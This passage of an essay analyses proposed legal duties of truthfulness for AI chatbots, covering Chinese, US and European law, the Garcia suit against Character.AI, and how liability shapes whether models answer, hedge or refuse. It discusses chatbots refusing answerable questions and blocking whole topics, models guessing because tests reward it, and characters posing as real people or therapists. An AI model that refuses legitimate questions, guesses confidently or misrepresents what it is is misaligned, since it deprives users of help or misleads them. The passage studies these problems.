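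| Chatbot's answer | Evans and colleagues | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "People use 10% of their brain." | Negligent falsehood | Careless, but a breach only if the provider's process was poor |
| "People use virtually all of it", with no source | Acceptable | Possibly careless, because it gives no source |
| "Minimum wages don't reduce employment." | Negligent, because it is overconfident | Careless, because it gives one side of a debate |
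| "They don't seem to reduce it much, but many people disagree." | Acceptable | Better, but may still neglect the other side's evidence |
| "I can't discuss that." | Acceptable | Possibly a failure, if the model often refuses |

Repeating the myth about the brain would be unacceptable under both proposals. Evans and colleagues would hold someone responsible for that answer, but Wachter and colleagues would look at how the provider had trained and checked the model, and would probably excuse a single mistake by a careful provider.

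The two proposals differ on how a chatbot should answer a question about minimum wages. Evans and colleagues require only that it not be overconfident, so it may take a side. They expect users who suspect it of citing evidence selectively to ask follow-up questions. Wachter and colleagues want the chatbot to represent the debate fairly from the start. This helps people who wouldn't think to ask, but someone has to decide what counts as a fair selection of economists.

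They also differ over refusals to answer. Evans and colleagues would almost always let a system decline to answer. Wachter and colleagues warn that refusals can do harm, because refusing to discuss past violence against an ethnic group helps to erase that violence from history.

### China's change of mind

China has considered both kinds of duty. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". Taken literally, this would have made every false answer a breach, however careful the company had been.

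Three months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China dropped that requirement from the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Companies must instead take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. *Full steam ahead*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes this as a change from regulating outcomes to regulating processes. Sun and Zeng's paper *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes the rules as China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

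The Hangzhou Internet Court had to decide what the softer rule meant in practice. It announced on 29 December 2025 that its judgment was final, and news reports followed in January. It had not published the full text by February, but two of the lawyers who have analysed the case describe its reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The judges divided a company's duty of care into three parts:

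- **Prohibited content:** the company must review toxic, harmful and illegal material strictly.
- **Warnings:** it must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with extra warnings on professional questions that affect someone's safety or property.
- **Accuracy:** it must use the industry's standard technical measures, so that its service is about as reliable as the market average. Services in fields such as healthcare and counselling must do more.

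The judges read "effective measures" as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee correct answers. They thought it technically unrealistic to expect a company to check everything a general-purpose chatbot says. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat. It had also completed the required government security filings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards.

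The chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company either. The court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to deliver its own offer, and thought the user could not reasonably rely on generated text as a commitment. A shop that set up its chatbot to offer customers a discount might therefore be bound by that offer.

The reasoning is weakest on measurement. The judges refused to apply strict product liability partly because generative AI lacks standard, stable qualities that anyone can inspect. But they also expected companies to reach the market's average reliability, which nobody can work out without measuring reliability. The published accounts mention filings and safeguards as evidence of care, but no error rate.

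Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and "pragmatic on accuracy". The strictest duty therefore covers what the state prohibits, whether or not it is false. A government can control AI speech without a truth standard, though having one would make the control look more respectable.

### Liability for each statement or a duty of process

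At 99% accuracy, the mortgage servicer's chatbot would still give 1,000 wrong answers a month. Under a rule that covers each statement, each wrong answer may be a breach even if no competitor does better, and a borrower who loses money because of one has a claim. Under a duty of process, a regulator would instead decide whether a 1% error rate is acceptable, and if it is, the borrower gets nothing.

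An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. A chatbot with a 1% error rate overall might be wrong far more often about drug doses. A regulator would need separate rates for different subjects. It would also have to count refusals, or a company could improve its figures by having its chatbot answer only easy questions.

Calibration has a similar weakness. Imagine two chatbots that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

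- One states 80% confidence every time.
- The other states 96% confidence in 75 answers, of which 72 are right, and 32% confidence in the other 25, of which 8 are right.

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second shows users which answers to check. A useful standard would therefore have to test whether a system is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

Evans and colleagues combine the two approaches by having certifiers judge whole systems and adjudicators judge single statements. Most recent rulings and proposals take only one. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the Munich court treated each AI summary as Google's own content, unlike an ordinary list of search results. New York's bill S7263 would likewise let users sue over a single harmful answer. The FTC's 2026 proposal and Sayyed's narrower version focus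 instead on how a developer designed and ran its system. None of the four sets a maximum error rate or requires calibration.

Liability for single statements works best when the victim is identifiable and the company could have checked the answer, as with the mortgage servicer's late fee. It would do little for the student, who has no loss to claim for and may never find out the answer was wrong. A duty of process could protect her, but only if someone measures the results. Otherwise a company could satisfy the duty by showing that it had taken the usual precautions, as the company in Hangzhou did.

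## Free speech and platform immunity as limits

An American legislature that enacted a truth duty for AI would soon have to defend it in court. The First Amendment limits both laws that restrict speech and private lawsuits over speech, which is why public figures suing for defamation have to prove actual malice. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. The two defences are hard to combine, because a company that calls an answer its own expression makes it harder to argue that somebody else supplied it.

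### Whose speech an answer might be

Chatbots have no constitutional rights at present, so any protection for their answers has to come from a person or a company.

The developer is the most obvious candidate for First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Texas and Florida laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to display and how. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and write its instructions. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the "steering" described in the FTC's proposal is editing in the Court's sense.

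The argument is much stronger for some answers than for others. If a developer trains a model to stay neutral on abortion, a neutral answer carries out a policy that people chose, but nobody chose to tell the borrower that her late-fee deadline was the 20th. *Moody* was also about selecting posts that people had written, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the result might differ if a company left the selection to an AI tool.

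In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think a company can use AI to produce speech that fits its own views, and that the First Amendment protects this like other corporate speech. They admit that it is a potentially hard question whether the protection covers words that nobody involved could have predicted, but add that courts may not need to answer it, because users have rights of their own.

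The First Amendment protects a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The decision rested on the rights of the American addressees, so the Court did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, and the right covers even material that officials consider false.

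This argument is stronger against a law that stops AI systems from answering than against one that penalises wrong answers. The borrower who asked when her lender would charge a fee gains nothing from a false date, but she would lose something if the developer responded to the penalty by refusing to discuss mortgages.

Users also have a right to express themselves. A candidate who asks a model to draft a speech, edits the draft and delivers it is speaking, just as she would be if an aide had drafted it. A truth duty on the model would limit what she could easily say, even if the law exempted her. This argument is much stronger for drafting than for answering questions, because a borrower who asks a model a question expresses nothing by receiving the reply.

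### Answers that nobody intended

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, rejects most of this. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that strong protection would defeat safety laws, which have to limit what AI systems can output. He argues by elimination:

1. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so its output can't be its own protected speech.
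2. Developers build chatbots to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones they have never considered and would reject. They can neither write nor predict a particular answer, so it expresses their thoughts no more than a child's remarks express her parents'.
3. Users ask questions to get something new, so the answer isn't their speech either.
4. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of those people has spoken.

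Salib would give chatbot output some protection, either as something people listen to or as a tool for making speech. Courts apply less demanding tests to laws that burden listening or tools. Salib and Volokh's group therefore agree that users have an interest in the output, but they disagree about how much the government must prove before it can interfere.

The second step is the most doubtful. Developers cannot predict each sentence, but they train models towards values they have chosen, and a chatbot that reliably declines to endorse candidates is following a human policy. Salib's description fits hallucinations much better. Nobody at OpenAI thought that Mark Walters had embezzled money, so it would be strange to protect the output as the expression of that thought.

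Several writers defend protecting AI output on broader grounds. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may output. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying protection ignores the people who communicate through these systems. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts examine the evidence in each case, such as how much of the training data people wrote and how much a prompt shaped the result. He finds that the output of current chatbots is still linked to people.

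That link can be very weak. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the hypothetical example of a man who tells an AI system to "take down" politicians who want to regulate AI, and lets it choose the targets, words and images. Under Mwafulirwa's approach, a court might find some human contribution, but it would be hard to attribute any particular message to the man.

Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, raises a practical objection to Salib's position. If the law protects human words and not machine words, someone has to tell them apart. OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and other detectors disproportionately flag people who write English as a second language. Platforms might therefore ask users to prove that they are human, which would take away their anonymity and still wouldn't show who wrote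 a given post.

Having to work out whether an unknown speaker is human is a serious problem for a rule about anonymous posts online. It matters much less for the duties that Evans and colleagues or Wachter and colleagues propose, which would fall on companies that openly run chatbots. Branum accepts that a law on a known chatbot provider's conduct doesn't require anyone to work this out.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

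Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, talked with a chatbot character for months and then killed himself. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. Conway, one of the first judges to face the free-speech question, declined to settle it.

According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025), the companies apparently made the unusual choice to rely on their users' right to receive the output rather than their own right to publish it. Goldman suggests they did this to avoid admitting that they were publishers, an admission that might have hurt them in a defamation case.

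In May 2025 Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The companies had pointed out that the First Amendment protects video games and other media, but they had not explained how a chatbot resembles those media, as Conway wanted them to.

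Some reports took this as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech, though Conway had only refused to decide the point before seeing evidence. Goldman thinks even leaving it open was wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only question is who is speaking. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. But Salib argues that, for constitutional purposes, speech needs a speaker with rights, so whether something is speech is hard to separate from who is speaking.

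Conway also allowed a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law to proceed. The claim relied partly on characters that insisted they were real people and on others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman objects that these were more like parts of a game than marketing. The ruling is still notable because the court allowed a deception claim that depended on what a chatbot told its users.

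The case never reached trial. It was among several that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Conway dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that she later extended the deadline.

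Another federal court in Florida may have to answer the question she left open. The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

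### Protection depends on the rule

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the First Amendment probably protects AI output, but that defamation law and the other established exceptions still apply. A truthfulness standard's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge therefore depend heavily on how legislators write it.

A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In *Alvarez*, the case about the invented medal, the government argued that false statements deserved no protection. Four justices feared that this would give officials a power without clear limits. Two more, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but still voted to strike the law down. They noted that valid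 laws against falsehood usually have a limit, such as requiring proof of harm to a particular victim. Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower law, which covers only people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit.

Commercial speech gets less protection than most other speech. Its core is speech that only proposes a transaction, though courts sometimes define commercial speech more broadly. The government can ban commercial speech that is misleading, but it usually has to try a disclosure requirement first if the speech is only potentially misleading.

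The government also has more power to require businesses to state facts than to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility. Such required disclosures must be factual and uncontroversial, and must not be unduly burdensome.

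Defamation law is constitutional because claimants must prove fault. At least on matters of public concern, they must show negligence or worse. A state that made companies liable for every false statement about a person, however careful the companies had been, would probably violate that requirement.

### Professional advice after *Chiles*

Professional advice is harder to classify. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let him continue because the federal statute did not cover impersonal advice to the public. Justice Byron White would have decided the case on constitutional grounds. He thought a state could license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment about that client's circumstances, but not someone who only publishes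 to the general public.

A chatbot can give both general information and personal advice within minutes. An explanation of how blood clots form resembles Lowe's newsletter. The reply to Scott Winters about the tenderness in his groin resembles a consultation, although OpenAI denies that anyone was exercising professional judgment.

The Court has since refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices, some of them about state-funded abortions. It recognised that the government has more freedom with two kinds of law, those that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and those that regulate professional conduct and affect speech only incidentally, such as a requirement that surgeons explain the risks before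 operating.

On 31 March 2026 the justices applied this to therapy that consisted only of talking. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that barred her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support. Chiles used no drugs or physical methods, and she objected to the law only as it applied to conversation. The lower courts had treated her therapy as conduct and asked only whether the law had a rational basis.

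In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices that calling talk a "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. Colorado's law let Chiles express one view to a client but not the other, and governments must nearly always avoid that kind of discrimination. The Court sent the case back for more rigorous review.

Colorado compared its law to malpractice claims. Gorsuch answered that a malpractice claimant must prove an injury and show that a breach of duty caused it, requirements that may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado could fine a counsellor or revoke her licence without proving injury or causation. Gorsuch also warned against letting professional consensus limit what people may say, since psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder and a state could then have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients.

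Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, agreed because Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint. She added that a viewpoint-neutral law on medical speech would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated medical care and that treatment given through speech is a form of medical care.

Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the power to enforce those standards. That seems right for laws that require professionals to give particular opinions, but overstated for lawsuits over careless advice that hurt someone, which the majority took care to distinguish.

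### Four rules for chatbots

No court has applied these cases to a truthfulness rule for AI. The table gives the likely results for four such rules, first if courts treat chatbot answers as fully protected speech and then if they adopt Salib's view.

| Rule | If answers are protected speech | On Salib's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading sales answers | Survives | Survives |
| Malpractice duty, with proof of carelessness and injury | Probably survives | Survives |
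| Compulsory notice of uncertainty | Probably survives if short and factual | Much the same, since the notice is the company's own statement |
| General duty of accuracy | Probably fails | Has a real chance |

The ban on misleading sales answers is the safest from legal challenge. When a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a coat is waterproof and it isn't, the statement is misleading commercial speech, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The mortgage servicer's false date probably belongs in the same category, because it concerns the terms of the servicer's own product. But a general-purpose assistant's answers do not become commercial speech just because users pay for a subscription, just as a novel does not become commercial speech because readers pay for it. If legislators extended the ban to everything such an assistant produces, they would in effect create a general duty of accuracy.

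A malpractice duty has the limits that Gorsuch emphasised. Winters would have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused his injury, and he would get nothing for advice that was merely unorthodox. The main uncertainty is whether a court would find a professional duty when no professional was involved. New York's bill S7263 is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because it requires no proof that the advice was false or careless. But it favours no viewpoint, so it would raise the question that Kagan left open. A ban on posing as a doctor is easier to defend than either, because it targets a specific lie that people rely on.

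A compulsory notice that "this system can make mistakes" is factual and hardly controversial, but its length could still be a problem. In *NIFLA* the Court objected to a notice for unlicensed centres that would have added 29 words to a two-word billboard, in as many as 13 languages. It is also unclear whether the easier test for commercial disclosures applies when the notice accompanies an answer that isn't commercial.

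A notice attached to each answer, such as "answers like this are right about 80% of the time", would help users more but would be harder to defend, because it is factual only if somebody has measured the 80%. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think current AI benchmarks are too unreliable for a legal mandate, though they expect this may change. They are more confident about a mandate to publish the system prompt, because it already exists and publishing it doesn't require the developer to endorse anything. A state would have the most trouble defending a requirement that a company label its own answer on a disputed political question as unreliable, because the company would have to profess a view it might not hold.

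The general duty of accuracy that Evans and colleagues propose conflicts with *Alvarez*. It would penalise a false statement even if nobody relied on it, nobody lost anything and nobody at the company knew it was false, so it lacks the limiting features that Breyer and Kagan looked for. Its supporters could not easily rely on the fact that the law already punishes fraud and defamation, because the government made that argument unsuccessfully in *Alvarez*, and Gorsuch repeated in *Chiles* that courts may not combine a few old exceptions into a broad new one.

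Wachter and colleagues' duty of process might survive a free speech challenge slightly more easily, because it doesn't penalise individual statements. A requirement to test a model and publish the results looks like a factual disclosure. A requirement to draw on "diverse" sources is more doubtful, since the Court held in *Moody* that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to achieve what it considers a better balance.

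If courts held that hallucinations are nobody's speech, a state could defend an accuracy duty under a more lenient test. The state would still have to account for users' interest in receiving answers and the interests of people who use chatbots to write.

### Who supplied the words

Section 230 can block a claim no matter how false or harmful the statement was. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

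The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* considers a model that fabricates a claim about a public figure, and finds no obvious provider of that claim. The user only asked the question, the developer only built the model, and the model isn't a legal person. Section 230 removes much of this difficulty by defining a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. A company can therefore lose its immunity without being the only author, and it is hard to argue that a company had no part in creating a sentence its own system composed.

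The user is sometimes the source. If a man types a false accusation against his neighbour and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the accusation comes from him. Frederick Riehl supplied only a link and asked for a summary, so the embezzlement story about Walters could hardly have come from him. It could not have come from the people who wrote the training data either, if none of them had accused Walters of embezzlement.

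The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. But Twitter was passing on posts its users had written, and the Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism statute.

Search summaries are harder than free composition because other people's pages do supply much of the material. Suppose a user searches for a restaurant and the summary reports that inspectors closed it for rats:

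- If the summary quotes a false newspaper story word for word, the information comes from the newspaper, and the search company is probably immune.
- If the summary accurately paraphrases the false story, the company wrote the sentence but the newspaper supplied the accusation. Courts have often let services edit other people's material without losing immunity, provided that the editing did not create the illegality, so the company has a reasonable argument.
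- If the newspaper was describing a different restaurant with a similar name, the accusation against this one is new. The company's argument is then much weaker.

Wolf River's complaint against Google fits the last description because, according to the Daily Journal, it alleges that the AI Overview generated new assertions. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) finds AI summaries an easier case than social media feeds, where a company arranges posts that users write. That is persuasive when the AI invents a claim. A faithful paraphrase is closer to what search engines have traditionally done, so a court would need to compare the summary with its sources before deciding.

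According to Branum, no court had decided as of August 2026 whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. The legislators who wrote the statute have said that it shouldn't. During oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or "digesting" other people's content. His remark has no legal force, and even under his distinction, Google could describe a summary as digesting.

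Judges have lately been reluctant to grant immunity at the start of lawsuits over generative AI, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that in *Bouck*, for example, a case about online advertising, the court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Other courts need not follow that ruling. Claimants can also avoid the immunity question by suing over a product's design or a company's lack of care. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that such claims have sometimes gone ahead where claims about publishing failed.

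A company that convinces a court that its AI's output reflects protected editorial choices may weaken its claim to immunity. In 2024 a federal appeals court, relying on *Moody*, ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore didn't cover them. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a chatbot, because it also writes the content it presents.

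Congress could settle the matter. A 2023 bill to deny Section 230 immunity for generative AI expired without passing. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the whole statute. It will also expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Repeal would be a clumsy way to deal with chatbots, because it would remove protection from every site that hosts users' posts, and no court has yet given developers immunity for their chatbots' answers.

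### How European courts balance the interests

In the United States, the category of speech often decides the case, whereas European judges more often weigh the competing interests directly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information but attaches "duties and responsibilities" to it. Governments may restrict expression by law where this is necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect health or reputation. Companies as well as individuals can rely on Article 10.

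A European court could accept that a chatbot's answer has some free-speech protection and still allow substantial regulation. Verfassungsblog (2025), discussing *Garcia*, argues that the First Amendment may protect some AI output but not all of it, and that the debate could affect European rules on liability and content moderation. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, considers the question under international law, where the right to free expression also includes receiving information.

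The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more latitude to regulate commercial statements than public debate. It applied this distinction in *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998). Hans Ulrich Hertel, a retired researcher, claimed that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. The manufacturers' association obtained an order under Swiss unfair-competition law that barred him from repeating the claim. The court found that Switzerland had violated his rights because he was contributing to a debate on public health, even if few scientists agreed with him.

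Free speech law gives much less protection to false statements of fact about identifiable people. German constitutional law does not protect factual claims that the speaker knows are false or that have been proved false. This helps explain why the Munich publishers could get an order against Google without proving fault.

Online services also have narrower immunity in Europe. The Digital Services Act protects companies that store information for their users, but a host can lose that protection if it learns of illegal content and does nothing. A company whose model writes a new accusation would struggle to argue that it was only storing content provided by someone else.

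A general accuracy duty would be more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe than in the United States, because Europe has no rule comparable to *Alvarez*. Legislators there would have to define the duty clearly and keep penalties proportionate to the harm. Under *Hertel*, they would also have to let a chatbot present a minority view on a scientific question, at least if it made clear that most scientists disagree.

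## Whether liability makes models more accurate or only more guarded

Even if a legal duty of truthfulness survived every constitutional challenge, it might not lead chatbots to give more true answers, because a company can avoid liability by having its chatbot decline to answer or attach a warning to everything. The company's choice will depend largely on what each option costs.

### When answering pays

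Suppose a right answer earns a company 1 point, a wrong answer costs it *c* points, and declining to answer earns nothing. The points stand for money and goodwill, and liability raises *c*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is more than zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the scoring rule in the tests that developers give their models, so that a model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining to answer scores zero. The model should then answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when *c* is 1, and more than 90% likely when *c* is 9.

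Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 60% chance on each of the other 40.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 9 | *c* = 9, and silence costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 81 | 57 | 81 |
| Wrong answers | 19 | 3 | 19 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Points gained by raising the 40 harder questions to 95% | 28 | 20 | 140 |

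The higher penalty leads to 16 fewer wrong answers but also 24 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but not for questions about opening hours.

The third case adds a penalty *u* for unhelpful silence, which lowers the threshold to (*c* − *u*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 9, any *u* above 3 restores all the answers, including the 16 wrong ones. At present *u* comes mostly from customers, who leave a chatbot that won't help them. The law seldom penalizes silence. Someone with the symptoms of a blood clot may be as badly off with no answer as with a wrong one, but she would struggle to sue a company whose chatbot had declined to discuss symptoms.

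The bottom row shows what the company would gain from research that made the model better at the harder questions. A higher penalty reduces that gain from 28 points to 20, because the company can already escape the penalty by not answering. But a higher penalty increases the gain from improving the answers the company keeps giving. Raising accuracy on the 60 easier questions from 95% to 99% is worth 4.8 points when *c* is 1 and 24 points when *c* is 9. So the same penalty can make a company more accurate where its model is already good and more guarded where it isn't. The company has a strong reason to work on the hard questions only if it also loses points for not answering.

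All this assumes that the company can tell the two groups of questions apart. If it can't, every question looks 81% likely to get a right answer. At *c* = 9 the company should then refuse all 100, and users lose 81 right answers.

The company's costs and benefits also differ from the user's. If it earns only a fifth of what a right answer is worth to the user but pays the full cost of a wrong one, its threshold at *c* = 1 rises from 50% to 83%. But most people who get a wrong answer never sue, which lowers the threshold again. I expect companies to favor caution in medicine, where a single injury can be very expensive, and guessing where losses are small, like the borrower's late fee.

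### Five ways to respond

A company that expects to pay for false answers can do five things:

- make the model more accurate, for example by having it look facts up
- have the model express doubt when it is likely to be wrong
- hedge every answer
- block whole topics or names
- display a disclaimer and leave the model alone

Adding a disclaimer costs a company almost nothing and blocking answers costs little, while making a model more accurate can be very expensive. Companies will tend to choose the cheapest response the law accepts, so the effect of each rule depends heavily on its details.

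| Rule | Response it mainly rewards |
|---|---|
| Deceptive-practices law, for a firm's answers about its own products | Accuracy, because the firm has the right answer and a disclaimer helps it little |
| Deceptive-practices law, for advertised error rates | Measuring accuracy, or advertising no figure |
| Negligence judged by industry practice | Accuracy up to competitors' level |
| US defamation law for public figures | Blocking a name after a complaint |
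| New York's bill S7263 | Blocking legal and other professional topics |
| The FTC's 2026 draft | Disclosing any hidden aim; it exempts ordinary hallucinations |
| Evans and colleagues' rule on negligent falsehoods | Calibrated doubt, or silence |
| Wachter and colleagues' duty of process | Sources and calibrated doubt, with less credit for silence |

A rule that excuses any output carrying a warning rewards companies for adding warnings. If other courts read the Walters ruling that way, *c* drops to zero for a company that displays a notice, and its best policy is to have its model answer every question. OpenAI's terms already include a warning that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", as AEI notes, so the company would not have to change anything.

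### Tests that reward guessing

Developers already work under a scoring rule of this kind, which comes from tests of language models rather than from law. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When *c* is zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

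OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Four of the same researchers later reran the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They also tried telling the models that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess.

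| Model and conditions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun and told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The last two rows are more useful on the question of liability because they describe one model with the same knowledge. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, getting roughly 6 of them right and 56 wrong. Users had therefore lost little when it declined to answer, since only about one in eleven of the withheld answers would have been right.

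Legal pressure that moved a company from the bottom row to the one above it would do a lot of good, even without adding to the model's knowledge. But a company probably couldn't achieve this just by telling its model about the penalty. The 2026 paper tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly every case, the models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

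A simple check worked better. The researchers had a model answer each question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they didn't. With no penalty stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A future claimant like Walters could argue that OpenAI should have taken this precaution. OpenAI could reply that it roughly triples the work of answering. The check also lowers scores on ordinary accuracy tests, so companies have a commercial reason to leave it out, but liability could give them a reason to include it.

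Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They put much of the blame on the tests rather than on the companies that choose to compete on them, but the paper's arithmetic is correct whichever is to blame.

It also implies a limit on how much liability can improve accuracy. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after its initial training, even if every document it learned from was correct. Fining the developer won't change that, but the developer can let the model look up the birthday or train it to answer "I don't know."

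Newer models are much better. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions scored from −100 to 100, on which the best models then scored only slightly above 0. The test rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so in effect *c* is 1.

By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index, which penalizes wrong answers, with a score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of questions and gave no full answer to the other 10%. Three Claude entries took the top places for accuracy, so Gemini 4 Carbon was right on at most 66% of questions and wrong on at most about 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index because it guessed less, and Claude Fable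 5.1 would have ranked above it without the penalty.

These gains came after OpenAI had won the Walters case, and competition between developers could explain them without any help from the law.

### The price of caution

Users lost little when GPT-5-mini declined to answer, but caution can be far more wasteful. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. When the model had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then let it abstain. They told it to be very careful, that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

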